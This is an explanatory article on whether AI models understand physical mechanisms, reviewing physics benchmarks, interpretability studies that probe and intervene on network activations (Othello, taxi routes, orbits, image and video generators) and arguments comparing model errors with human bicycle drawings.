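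The official answer is that the lever stays level, which requires the lighter weight to be exactly four times as far from the pivot as the heavier one. Mak and colleagues themselves write that the physics implies it should not balance. If the answer key is wrong, a model that read the picture perfectly would be marked wrong. The benchmark has only 21 questions of this type, so each is worth nearly five percentage points of the score on them.

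Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 made a different error on a question about where a string was attached to a piece of cardboard, relative to the cardboard's centre of gravity. The official answer was to the left, but both models answered that it was above, because a hanging object comes to rest with its centre of gravity directly below the string. That rule is correct, but the models did not check whether it applied. It holds only once the object hangs freely, and in these experiments a hand holds the object in place until its release.

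The full multiple-choice test has 122 questions, each with four options, about hanging objects, levers, and objects on a sheet of paper that someone pulls away. Mak and colleagues tested 22 models from 2025 or earlier and did not report scores for people. GPT-5 did best on hanging objects and levers, and o4-mini did best on the paper questions, with 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.5% on the paper questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

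If GPT-5's errors came from failing to identify the right law, naming the law should have helped. The researchers tried both naming it and giving the model a procedure, such as listing the weights and distances before comparing torques.

| What GPT-5 received | Hanging objects | Levers | Paper pulled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 70.0% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| The question and the name of the law | 50.0% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
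| The question and a procedure | 65.8% | 71.4% | 82.5% |

Most of these differences amount to one or two questions and could be due to chance. The largest is the drop from 70% to 50% on hanging objects. The hint referred to the rule that the centre of gravity comes to rest below the string, so it may have encouraged the same mistake Gemini and Grok made with the cardboard.

The look of the picture affected accuracy more than the hints did. GPT-5 answered 70% of the hanging-object questions correctly with real scenes but only 35% with matching scenes from a simulator. The physics was the same in both, so GPT-5 probably scored lower because it had trouble interpreting the simulated pictures.

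### Chain reactions

The most recent of these tests, *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), includes models from autumn 2026. It tested 30 models on still pictures in which someone is about to push a ball. The ball will set off three to five mechanisms, such as pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, and the model must say which cartoon people in the scene will die. A physics simulator provides the correct answers.

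The scenes come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which determines whether a particular person survives. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, with spikes under the arm and a person below. When the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, the ball tips the seesaw and the spikes hit the person. When it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw does not tip. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the opposite outcome in both scenes.

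A model that gives the same answer for both scenes is right about this person exactly half the time. The table shows results for 62 pairs, first without help and then with the deciding calculation written out. To be counted as correct in the last column, the model must predict everyone's fate correctly in both scenes.

| Model | Right about the deciding person | Everything right in both scenes |
|---|---|---|
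| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% / 82% | 34% / 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% / 92% | 34% / 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% / 83% | 34% / 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% / 85% | 24% / 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% / 91% | 13% / 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% / 90% | 16% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52% / 50% | 3% / 8% |

The last row shows results for the Qwen model that Ansah and colleagues tested. On the deciding person, it did no better than always giving the same answer, even when given the calculation. This shows that small models can be a misleading guide to the best ones.

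OpenAI's models also improved quickly. On the full set of 427 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted everything correctly in 13% of pairs, while GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, did so in 39%. Ferrara did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

Ferrara gave three Claude models several kinds of help to locate the source of their errors. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text raised their accuracy on the deciding person by only two to five points, so misreading the picture explains little of their trouble. Pointing out which step would decide the outcome raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 58% to 73% but helped Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 much less. Writing out the calculation raised accuracy to between 82% and 91% for all three.

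However, the calculation gave the models both a rule and quantities that a still picture can't show, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge. Without help, a model has to work these out from the earlier steps in the chain, and an error in any step can spoil the prediction. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the models lacked the rule or couldn't estimate the numbers to put into it.

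On some mechanisms, models failed even with the calculation. The four Claude models that took the full test scored only 61% to 68% on pendulums, where the calculation has to cover both the ball striking the pendulum and the pendulum's swing. These errors are clearer cases of failing to apply a rule, because the prompt contained the rule and its inputs.

Ferrara concludes that no model predicts these scenes reliably, but did not test people. Few people could tell by eye whether a quarter of a square on a counterweight will stop a seesaw from tipping, even if they know what a counterweight is for. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model understands seesaws less well than a person does.

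The other people in the scenes are a rougher test, because the small change does not affect them. The four Claude models correctly judged what would happen to them 85% to 90% of the time, although always giving the same answer would also get some of these cases right. The faults in bicycle drawings are more like this rougher problem, because a person can see without calculating anything that a frame tube attached to the front hub stops the wheel from steering.

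The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Without help, the same four Claude models gave high-confidence answers about the deciding person in 63% to 76% of scenes, but only about 60% of those answers were correct.

### Knowing what to measure

Someone who understands a mechanism should also know which facts about it matter for a given question. Suppose a short push gives a block a fixed impulse J, and the question is whether it will slide past a mark. The distance it slides is

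d = J² / (2μgm²)

where μ is the friction, g is gravity and m is the block's mass. Take an impulse of 2 newton-seconds and a block that weighs either 1 or 2 kilograms. If an earlier test showed that the friction is 0.2, the lighter block would slide 1.02 metres and the heavier one 0.26. With the mark at half a metre, one has to weigh the block to know the answer. If the friction is only 0.05, the distances are 4.1 and 1.02 metres, so either block passes the mark and weighing it is a waste of effort.

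In *New Evidence, Same Choice*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) built pairs of problems like this about sliding, bouncing and springs. A picture showed the result of the earlier test, and the model had to either answer at once or choose another measurement. They tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the models responded without reasoning first, they made the same choice for both problems in at least 95% of the pairs, although the right choice always differed. When allowed a little reasoning, the best model got both choices right in 5.9% of the pairs.

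Choosing badly is only one cause of these failures. Qwen2.5-VL 7B could usually read the picture but could not turn the reading into a prediction. It read the ruler correctly 84% of the time, but when it had to choose between two values for the property that the test measured, it was right only 53.5% of the time. It also got only half of the yes-or-no questions right when the prompt gave all the values as numbers.

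The answer format can itself cause failures. Another model, Pixtral, scored 0.1% on the questions with all the values given, because it usually began a calculation and hit a 16-token limit. With a 256-token limit, it scored 45.5%. A 16-token limit would also hamper a person who needed to work out the formula. Saha and colleagues tested no frontier models.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In a tool problem, surface features and function can suggest different choices. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, describes an experiment with children aged three to seven, adults and several language models. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which looks irrelevant but has a round base to trace.

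Children chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. The best model, GPT-4, chose it about 75% of the time, and the worst less than 10%. When asked only which objects belong together, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Children were good at both tasks, but the models were better at associating objects than at finding a new use for one.

The scores are out of date, since all the models are from 2023 or earlier, but they do show that a system can learn something about what objects can do without ever handling one. GPT-4 usually picked the object that would work. It may have worked out that a teapot's round base can guide a pencil, or it may have read about people tracing circles around cups and plates. Success on a less common task, such as choosing something to replace a broken bicycle chain, would make the second explanation less likely.

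## Studies of what models represent internally

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two tiny networks that draw the same skull. Testing outputs can't reveal such differences, so researchers also study the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

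### Two ways to draw a skull

Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network can do.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked their favourites from 15 pictures and the site made altered copies of the networks that produced them. For the second, Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout but random *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. They trained it in the usual way, adjusting the weights little by little until it reproduced the skull.

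Inside the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of the skull match from the early layers onward, while in the trained network they don't match until the final layer. The Picbreeder network also has separate units that correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one of its weights makes the mouth taller or shorter, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the skull in ways that make no sense.

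Kumar and colleagues say that the Picbreeder network has a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. The trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*, which stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces and lets features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in large models.

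For comparison, an SVG file can draw a bicycle's wheels by defining one wheel of radius 40 and placing it twice, or by defining two separate circles of radius 40. The pictures are identical, but changing a radius from 40 to 50 enlarges both wheels in the first file and only one in the second. The second file is fractured, and it would also be entangled if the same edit moved the saddle.

The skulls show that both kinds of organisation are possible, but not how common either is in large models. Picbreeder's visitors may have favoured well-organised networks without knowing it, since a picture with sensible variations gives people more to choose from. Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to display, although they published the full set and found the same contrast in two other pictures.

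Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it didn't use one procedure for all addition. A later model that gets both sums right might still use separate procedures, so correct answers can't show that it uses only one.

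Two follow-up papers appeared in November 2026. *Are UFOs Real?* proposes an extra training penalty meant to produce unified representations. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* links such representations to keeping old skills while learning new ones.

### Probing and intervention

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. In *probing*, researchers record the activations for many inputs with a known property, such as whether the frame in a picture reaches the front hub. They then train a small separate program, the *probe*, to predict that property from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

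score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The activations are h₁ to hₙ. Training the probe sets w₁ to wₙ and b but doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts the property correctly for new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

A probe might do well only because the information was easy to extract from the input. To check for this, researchers often train the same kind of probe on an untrained network. If it does just as well there, training the network has added nothing the probe can detect.

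Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Vo and colleagues' classifier could detect a fifth leg from the activations of a vision-language model, but the model's answer was still "four".

*Intervention* tests whether the network uses the information that a probe detects. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation so that the probe reads a different value, then let the network finish. If the network does not use its information about the front hub, the drawing should stay the same. If the drawing changes to match the new value, the information helps to control the output. Intervention therefore gives stronger evidence than probing, but it needs a control, because any large disturbance could change the output. A random change of the same size should not have the same effect.

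*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how the two methods can give conflicting results. Probes found information about the order of coloured squares in a model's representation of a picture. But swapping that information at the squares' locations did not reliably change the model's answer, because the model had also spread the information over the background. An intervention can therefore fail because researchers changed the wrong place, even if the network uses the information.

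In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) add that before saying a network has learned a world model, researchers should check that what they found is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. To know which moves are legal, one has to know the colour of every disc on the board.

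For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of Othello moves, such as C5 or D6, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02% when they left one of the four possible opening moves, and so about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data.

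Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, while its error rate on the untrained network was near 26%.

The poor result with linear probes depended on how the researchers described the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board from the same network if pieces are labeled by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A probe can therefore miss information that the network represents because researchers described that information in the wrong form.

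For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it omitted and the illegal moves it predicted.

| Altered board | Errors without intervention | Errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|
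| Could occur in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in any game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The boards in the second row are the stronger test. No training game could have contained them, so the network could not have memorised their legal moves.

How much structure a network learns also depends on its training games. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) forced both networks to continue from unexpected moves. The network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately. The cause is uncertain because championship games cover fewer kinds of position and the network also had far fewer of them to learn from.

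### Depth in an image generator

The Othello network is small and does only one thing. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) studied a full-size public image generator, the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images without depth measurements. The paper tested whether the model nevertheless represents which parts of a scene are near and which pixels belong to the main object.

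The study generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617. Two other AI models labelled the depth and the main object in each, because an invented scene has no true values for these. Linear probes were trained on 246 of the pictures, then tested on predicting the labels for the other 371.

Chen and colleagues measured the match for the main object with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (predicted area + labelled area)

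If each area covers 10,000 pixels and they share 8,500, the score is 17,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.85. The probes averaged this score, compared with at most 0.30 on an untrained network. For depth, their average error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best on the untrained network.

Much of this information appears early. The generator removed noise in 15 steps, and the probes did nearly as well after the fifth step as after the last, although a person could hardly make out anything in the picture at that point. The generator seems to determine the layout of a scene before the details.

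To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe placed the main object 90 to 120 pixels away horizontally and vertically. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the new picture usually moved too, matching its intended position with a typical Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. A similar intervention on depth reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.63.

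The generator therefore uses some information about how a scene is arranged, not only about colours and textures. But a bicycle's chain and frame are at almost the same depth, so this is not evidence that the generator represents what the chain connects. Chen and colleagues also discarded the visibly corrupted pictures, about a tenth of the total, because the labelling models could not handle them. So the results don't show what happens inside the generator when it draws a badly distorted object.

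### Parts of objects

*PartConcepts* (Kuruvilla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of object parts inside FLUX.2, a recent public image generator. The study examined the model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt affects each region of the picture. The maps for phrases such as "left front leg" were spread over several regions, and the model often failed to follow instructions about a single limb.

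Kuruvilla and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the link between the words and the picture. Earlier studies had found that the visual activations of image generators are detailed enough to match points on one animal with the same points on another. Kuruvilla and colleagues added a trained component that turns each phrase into one unit tied to the correct region of the picture. On a test of finding specific parts, such as the left lower arm, their method scored 54.7, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier method. With the component added, the generator could also colour one arm green and the other purple.

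This may explain some of the labelling errors in pictures of bicycles. A generator could draw two pedals correctly and still fail to connect the words "left pedal" with one of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Kuruvilla and colleagues trained their component on pictures with labelled parts, and some of the knowledge may have come from that training.

A model could also locate a part without knowing what it does. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to studying function by examining how well vision models mark the regions of an object that a person can use, such as a handle. The models that did this best also organised their activations by part. But a handle often has a typical shape, so a model might recognise one without representing what happens when somebody pulls it.

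### Motion in video models

A single video frame doesn't show speed or gravity. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for these quantities inside three public video models with 5 to 14 billion parameters. They simulated 200 clips each of balls rolling, colliding and flying through the air, so they knew the exact values. They added noise to the clips, ran each model for one denoising step, and trained linear probes on its activations.

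Probes on the activations predicted speed, direction, momentum and gravity well. In some cases, a matching probe on the noisy input did no better than chance. Gravity was hard to predict from the input even without noise, while the probes on the activations did much better. The information was concentrated at the ball, in about 1% to 2% of the clip's locations.

Kneifl and colleagues also intervened on one quantity, the direction of rolling. Adding the probe's direction back into the activations reversed the way the ball rolled. They did not show the same effect for gravity or momentum, so it is less clear that the models use those.

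*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes could also distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones using the internal representations of three smaller video models. These probes often did better than probes applied to networks designed for analysing video. Video models still produce impossible motion, so they seem to contain information about physical plausibility that isn't always used when they generate video.

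*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out a missing control in this research. At every step, a diffusion model implies an estimate of the finished video. If a probe could read a ball's speed just as well from that estimate as from the model's activations, success on the activations would not be evidence that the model represents speed separately. The activations might only encode roughly what the video will look like.

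### Taxi routes and a broken map

The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues is the best-known evidence that a model can produce good outputs despite poor internal structure. They trained networks of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third contained random routes.

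All the networks predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. This is a weak test. In a simplified version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks could detect when two routes led to the same place. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same turns open to them, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations for both routes. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The networks trained on the two kinds of shortest path scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

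They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-route network's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The practical consequences appeared when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the chosen turns with random legal ones, as a road closure might require. The table shows how many routes remained valid.

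| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Public language models showed similar inconsistencies. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. All the language models were from 2024 or earlier.

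### Losing one's place on a good map

A network can produce a wrong turn because its internal map is inaccurate or because it tracks its position on an accurate map incorrectly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of Vafa and colleagues' random-route network and concluded that its internal map was accurate.

For each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction u. By comparing new activations with these directions, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

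Their intervention moved the taxi inside the network. Suppose it is at intersection X, one turn from its destination, and that reaching the destination from intersection T would take a different turn. Beckmann and colleagues changed the activations h as follows:

new h = h + 1.5 × u(T) − 1.5 × u(X)

If the network uses its position to choose a turn, it should now choose the correct turn for T. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% with random intersections and none without the change. Other tests also recovered most of the streets, and a probe recovered 89%.

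The errors arose mainly on long rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. In them, the signal for the taxi's position became weaker, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, so many rides with detours still failed.

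The positive result in Beckmann and colleagues' reply does not extend to the other networks. In the one trained on shortest paths, they could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections and recover 24% of the streets. Vafa and colleagues' diagnosis therefore still fits the networks trained on efficient routes, but seems wrong for the one trained on random walks.

Something similar could explain DeepSeek's bicycle, whose frame missed both hubs by 30 units. A model might represent the frame correctly but fail to retain the frame's position in the picture. This is only an analogy, since nobody has examined DeepSeek's activations while it draws.

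### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity, which also applies to other problems. The force between the sun and a planet is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

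Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like this law. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained it a little further to predict forces instead of positions, and it did poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on a mass and not on distance at all:

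F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

The same program found Newton's law when it used a comparison model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method was not at fault.

Unlike probing, which checks whether a network contains information about forces, this test checks whether the network uses that information when it learns a related task. Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests with networks trained on Othello. These networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Prior training on Othello didn't help their standard network give the same answer for move lists that lead to the same board. Such a network could contain the whole board and still learn new tasks from a cruder summary of it.

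*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to learn the law of gravity to the network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones. The network had to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly, and therefore lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity.

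Liu and colleagues trained small networks on exact coordinates instead, with some noise added to make them robust. The result depended on how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. With only two, it needs something like the force. Over a short time step Δt,

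next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration is 1/r² and the time step is 0.2. A planet at distance 1 therefore moves about 0.04 off the straight line, and one at distance 2 moves about 0.01.

The same formula makes the result with two positions less impressive, because the acceleration is a simple sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it must predict. A network that predicts accurately might therefore contain the acceleration in readable form without representing gravity itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to exclude this kind of trivial case. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the force or test whether their networks could apply it to a new task.

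Their result with 100 positions matters more for the patchwork idea. A network that doesn't use Newton's law may still have an organised representation, though not the one researchers expected. In this case, the network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the network with two.

### Predictions for an altered bicycle

None of these studies tested bicycles. The predictions in this table are inferences about what would happen if a model represented bicycles in the way each study found.

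| Study | Network | Prediction for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Small, trained only on Othello | If researchers changed the internal position of the chain, the model's answer about which wheel it drives would change too, even for a chain that no training picture shows |
| Depth | Public image generator | The chain could pass correctly in front of the frame and still lead to the wrong wheel |
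| Parts in FLUX.2 | Public image generator | The model could draw a good chain but fail to alter only the rear half on request |
| Rolling balls | Public video models | Each wheel could turn at a steady speed without the right ratio between pedals and rear wheel |
| Taxi, shortest paths | Small, trained only on routes | Ordinary bicycles would look right, but one unusual tube would lead to further errors in the frame |
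| Taxi, random routes | Small, trained only on routes | The model would represent the right connections but sometimes put a tube in the wrong place, mostly in unusual drawings |
| Orbits | Small, trained only on orbits | The model would draw standard gears well, but its rule for how gears affect speed would vary between bicycles |
| Skull from ordinary training | Tiny, draws one picture | An internal change meant to move the chain would also distort unrelated parts |

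Some of the faulty pictures in earlier sections resemble these predictions. When Davis asked ChatGPT for a bicycle with no wheels, it left one wheel in place and broke the chain, much as the shortest-path networks went wrong after a detour. But we can't tell from the picture alone whether the cause was the same.

Researchers could test this on a video model. They would need clips of bicycles whose chain runs to the rear wheel and of others whose chain runs to the front wheel, as on some recumbents. They could train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds. They would then change the activations so that the probe's output was "front wheel" while the model generated a new clip of an ordinary bicycle with its rear wheel off the ground.

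If the model represents only the chain's appearance, the chain should move to the front but the pedals should still turn the rear wheel. If it represents what the chain does, the pedals should drive the front wheel instead. The probe's training clips would have to show both kinds of bicycle coasting, with the pedals still. Otherwise, the probe might learn to recognise which wheel the pedals turn, and changing that representation would alter the motion even if the model had never linked the motion to the chain.

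## Arguments about what a faulty drawing shows

Someone who sees a bicycle like Sonnet 5's, with two frame tubes attached to the front hub and no chain, may reason as follows:

1. Anyone who understood bicycles would not draw this.
2. The model drew it.
3. So the model does not understand bicycles.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes the second premise, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first. That premise is a claim about anything that understands bicycles, including people.

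### People who make the same mistakes

In Lawson's first group, 44% drew a bicycle that would not work. Almost all the non-experts in her study had learned to ride, and presumably they could all recognise a bicycle in the street. If that is enough for understanding bicycles, the first premise is false. A defender of the argument can reply that these people don't understand bicycles either, but then the faulty drawing doesn't distinguish models from a large share of adults.

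Lawson's results for cycling experts are a bigger problem for the premise. Most of these experts cycled at least once a week, yet 9% made an error when drawing. One woman in the study who cycled most days made errors with both the frame and the chain.

People also fail to use knowledge they have. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give an example in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon calls the boy "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have given it even in versions where the mother has died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer.

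A weaker premise is still plausible: someone who understands bicycles is *less likely* to draw this. Suppose a room contains 100 people like Lawson's experts and 100 like her first group. About 9 of the experts and 44 of the others will make an error, so the chance that a faulty drawing came from an expert is

9 ÷ (9 + 44) ≈ 17%

Before anyone looked at the drawing, the chance that the person understood bicycles was 50%. Among people, a faulty drawing is fairly good evidence of missing knowledge. The corresponding numbers for models are unknown, because nobody knows how often a model that understood bicycles would still draw one incorrectly in SVG.

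Grzankowski and colleagues give a cautious version of the argument from error, in which a failure should lower our confidence that a model has an ability only if no other explanation is equally good. For example, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like a problem with eyesight than with counting. Writing coordinates without seeing the picture may be a similar handicap.

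### Whether the errors differ in kind

One reply is that human and machine errors only look alike. A person forgets where a bicycle's chain goes, while a model combines shapes without understanding what they represent. If so, the same kind of help should not work equally well for both.

| Help | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking more | No fewer errors when told to think about function | Often better drawings, but GLM-5.4's bicycle would not steer even at its highest setting |
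| Looking | Far fewer errors with a real bicycle in view | Mixed results after seeing their own drawings |

People's errors seem to come mainly from missing information, which they could get by looking but not by thinking. Fable 5.1 drew much better after long reasoning, so it may have had the information all along. If so, the model differs from people in this respect, but the difference would not support the argument from error, because the model would know more about bicycles than its quick drawings suggest.

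The two kinds of help were not equivalent, however. A real bicycle shows the right answer, but Glaser showed the models their own drawings, which Lawson's participants could also see throughout. Showing a model a photograph of a bicycle would be a closer match. The extra thinking also differed. Lawson gave a hint a few sentences long, and her whole test took at most ten minutes, while Fable 5.1 spent nearly 14 minutes on its best drawing. These comparisons are too loose to establish that the errors differ in kind.

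Even a proven difference between how a model and a person work might not show that the model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticise the assumption that any such difference does. Whether a model has an ability depends on how widely its method works. A model that added numbers by an unusual method would be able to add if the method worked for any numbers, but not if it only looked up stored sums.

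### Why the error rates cannot be compared

Lawson's 44% is not directly comparable with the share of a model's bicycles that would not work. Her participants added three things to a printed sketch that already had the wheels in the right place, while a model in Willison's test has to draw the whole bicycle and a pelican. Lawson also scored the drawings by fixed rules, which did not count a missing frame as an error, whereas Willison judges the overall result by eye.

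The percentages also measure different things. Lawson's 44% is a share of people, each of whom drew one bicycle, while a model's error rate is the share of one system's attempts that go wrong. A model that fails in 44 of 100 attempts is more like one person who usually gets it right than a group of 100 people in which 44 have the wrong idea.

Unequal preparation can also distort such comparisons. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at following the grammar of deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had none of these. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

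No published study seems to have given models Lawson's task. The closest is *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI* (2024), which used the clock drawing test, a screening test for dementia. The models drew the numbers, hands and outline well, but they often put the numbers in the wrong order or showed the wrong time. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5 got the time right. The study used a standard scoring scheme, in which a patient's low score suggests the loss of an ability that healthy adults normally have. A low score doesn't mean the same thing for a model, and nobody has established what it does indicate. The models tested are also now two years old.

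Models sometimes outperform people on visual tasks. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) adapted a test of mental imagery from psychology, using new items that could not have been in the models' training data, and the best models scored higher than people.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

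Infants may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. In psychologists' experiments, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs but never the grammar. This made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability for language and not just the right vocal tract.

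Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can make a language model fail at something it is competent to do:

- **Extra demands of the task.** Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or they can check which one the model itself gives a higher probability. The direct check often produces better results, because the model doesn't also have to answer a question about grammar.
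- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.
- **Interference.** A small network can learn a general method for a kind of addition and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers it memorised earlier get in the way.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that heavier auxiliary demands lowered models' scores on four kinds of task, including analogies and judgements of grammar. Scores fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A faulty drawing of a bicycle from a small model is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the same drawing from a large one.

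The direct check could also work for bicycles. A researcher could write two SVG files that differ only in where one tube ends, and see which file the model assigns a higher probability, without having the model draw anything. A higher probability for the correct file might still reflect how common the usual shape is in the training data, so the researcher should include unusual bicycles.

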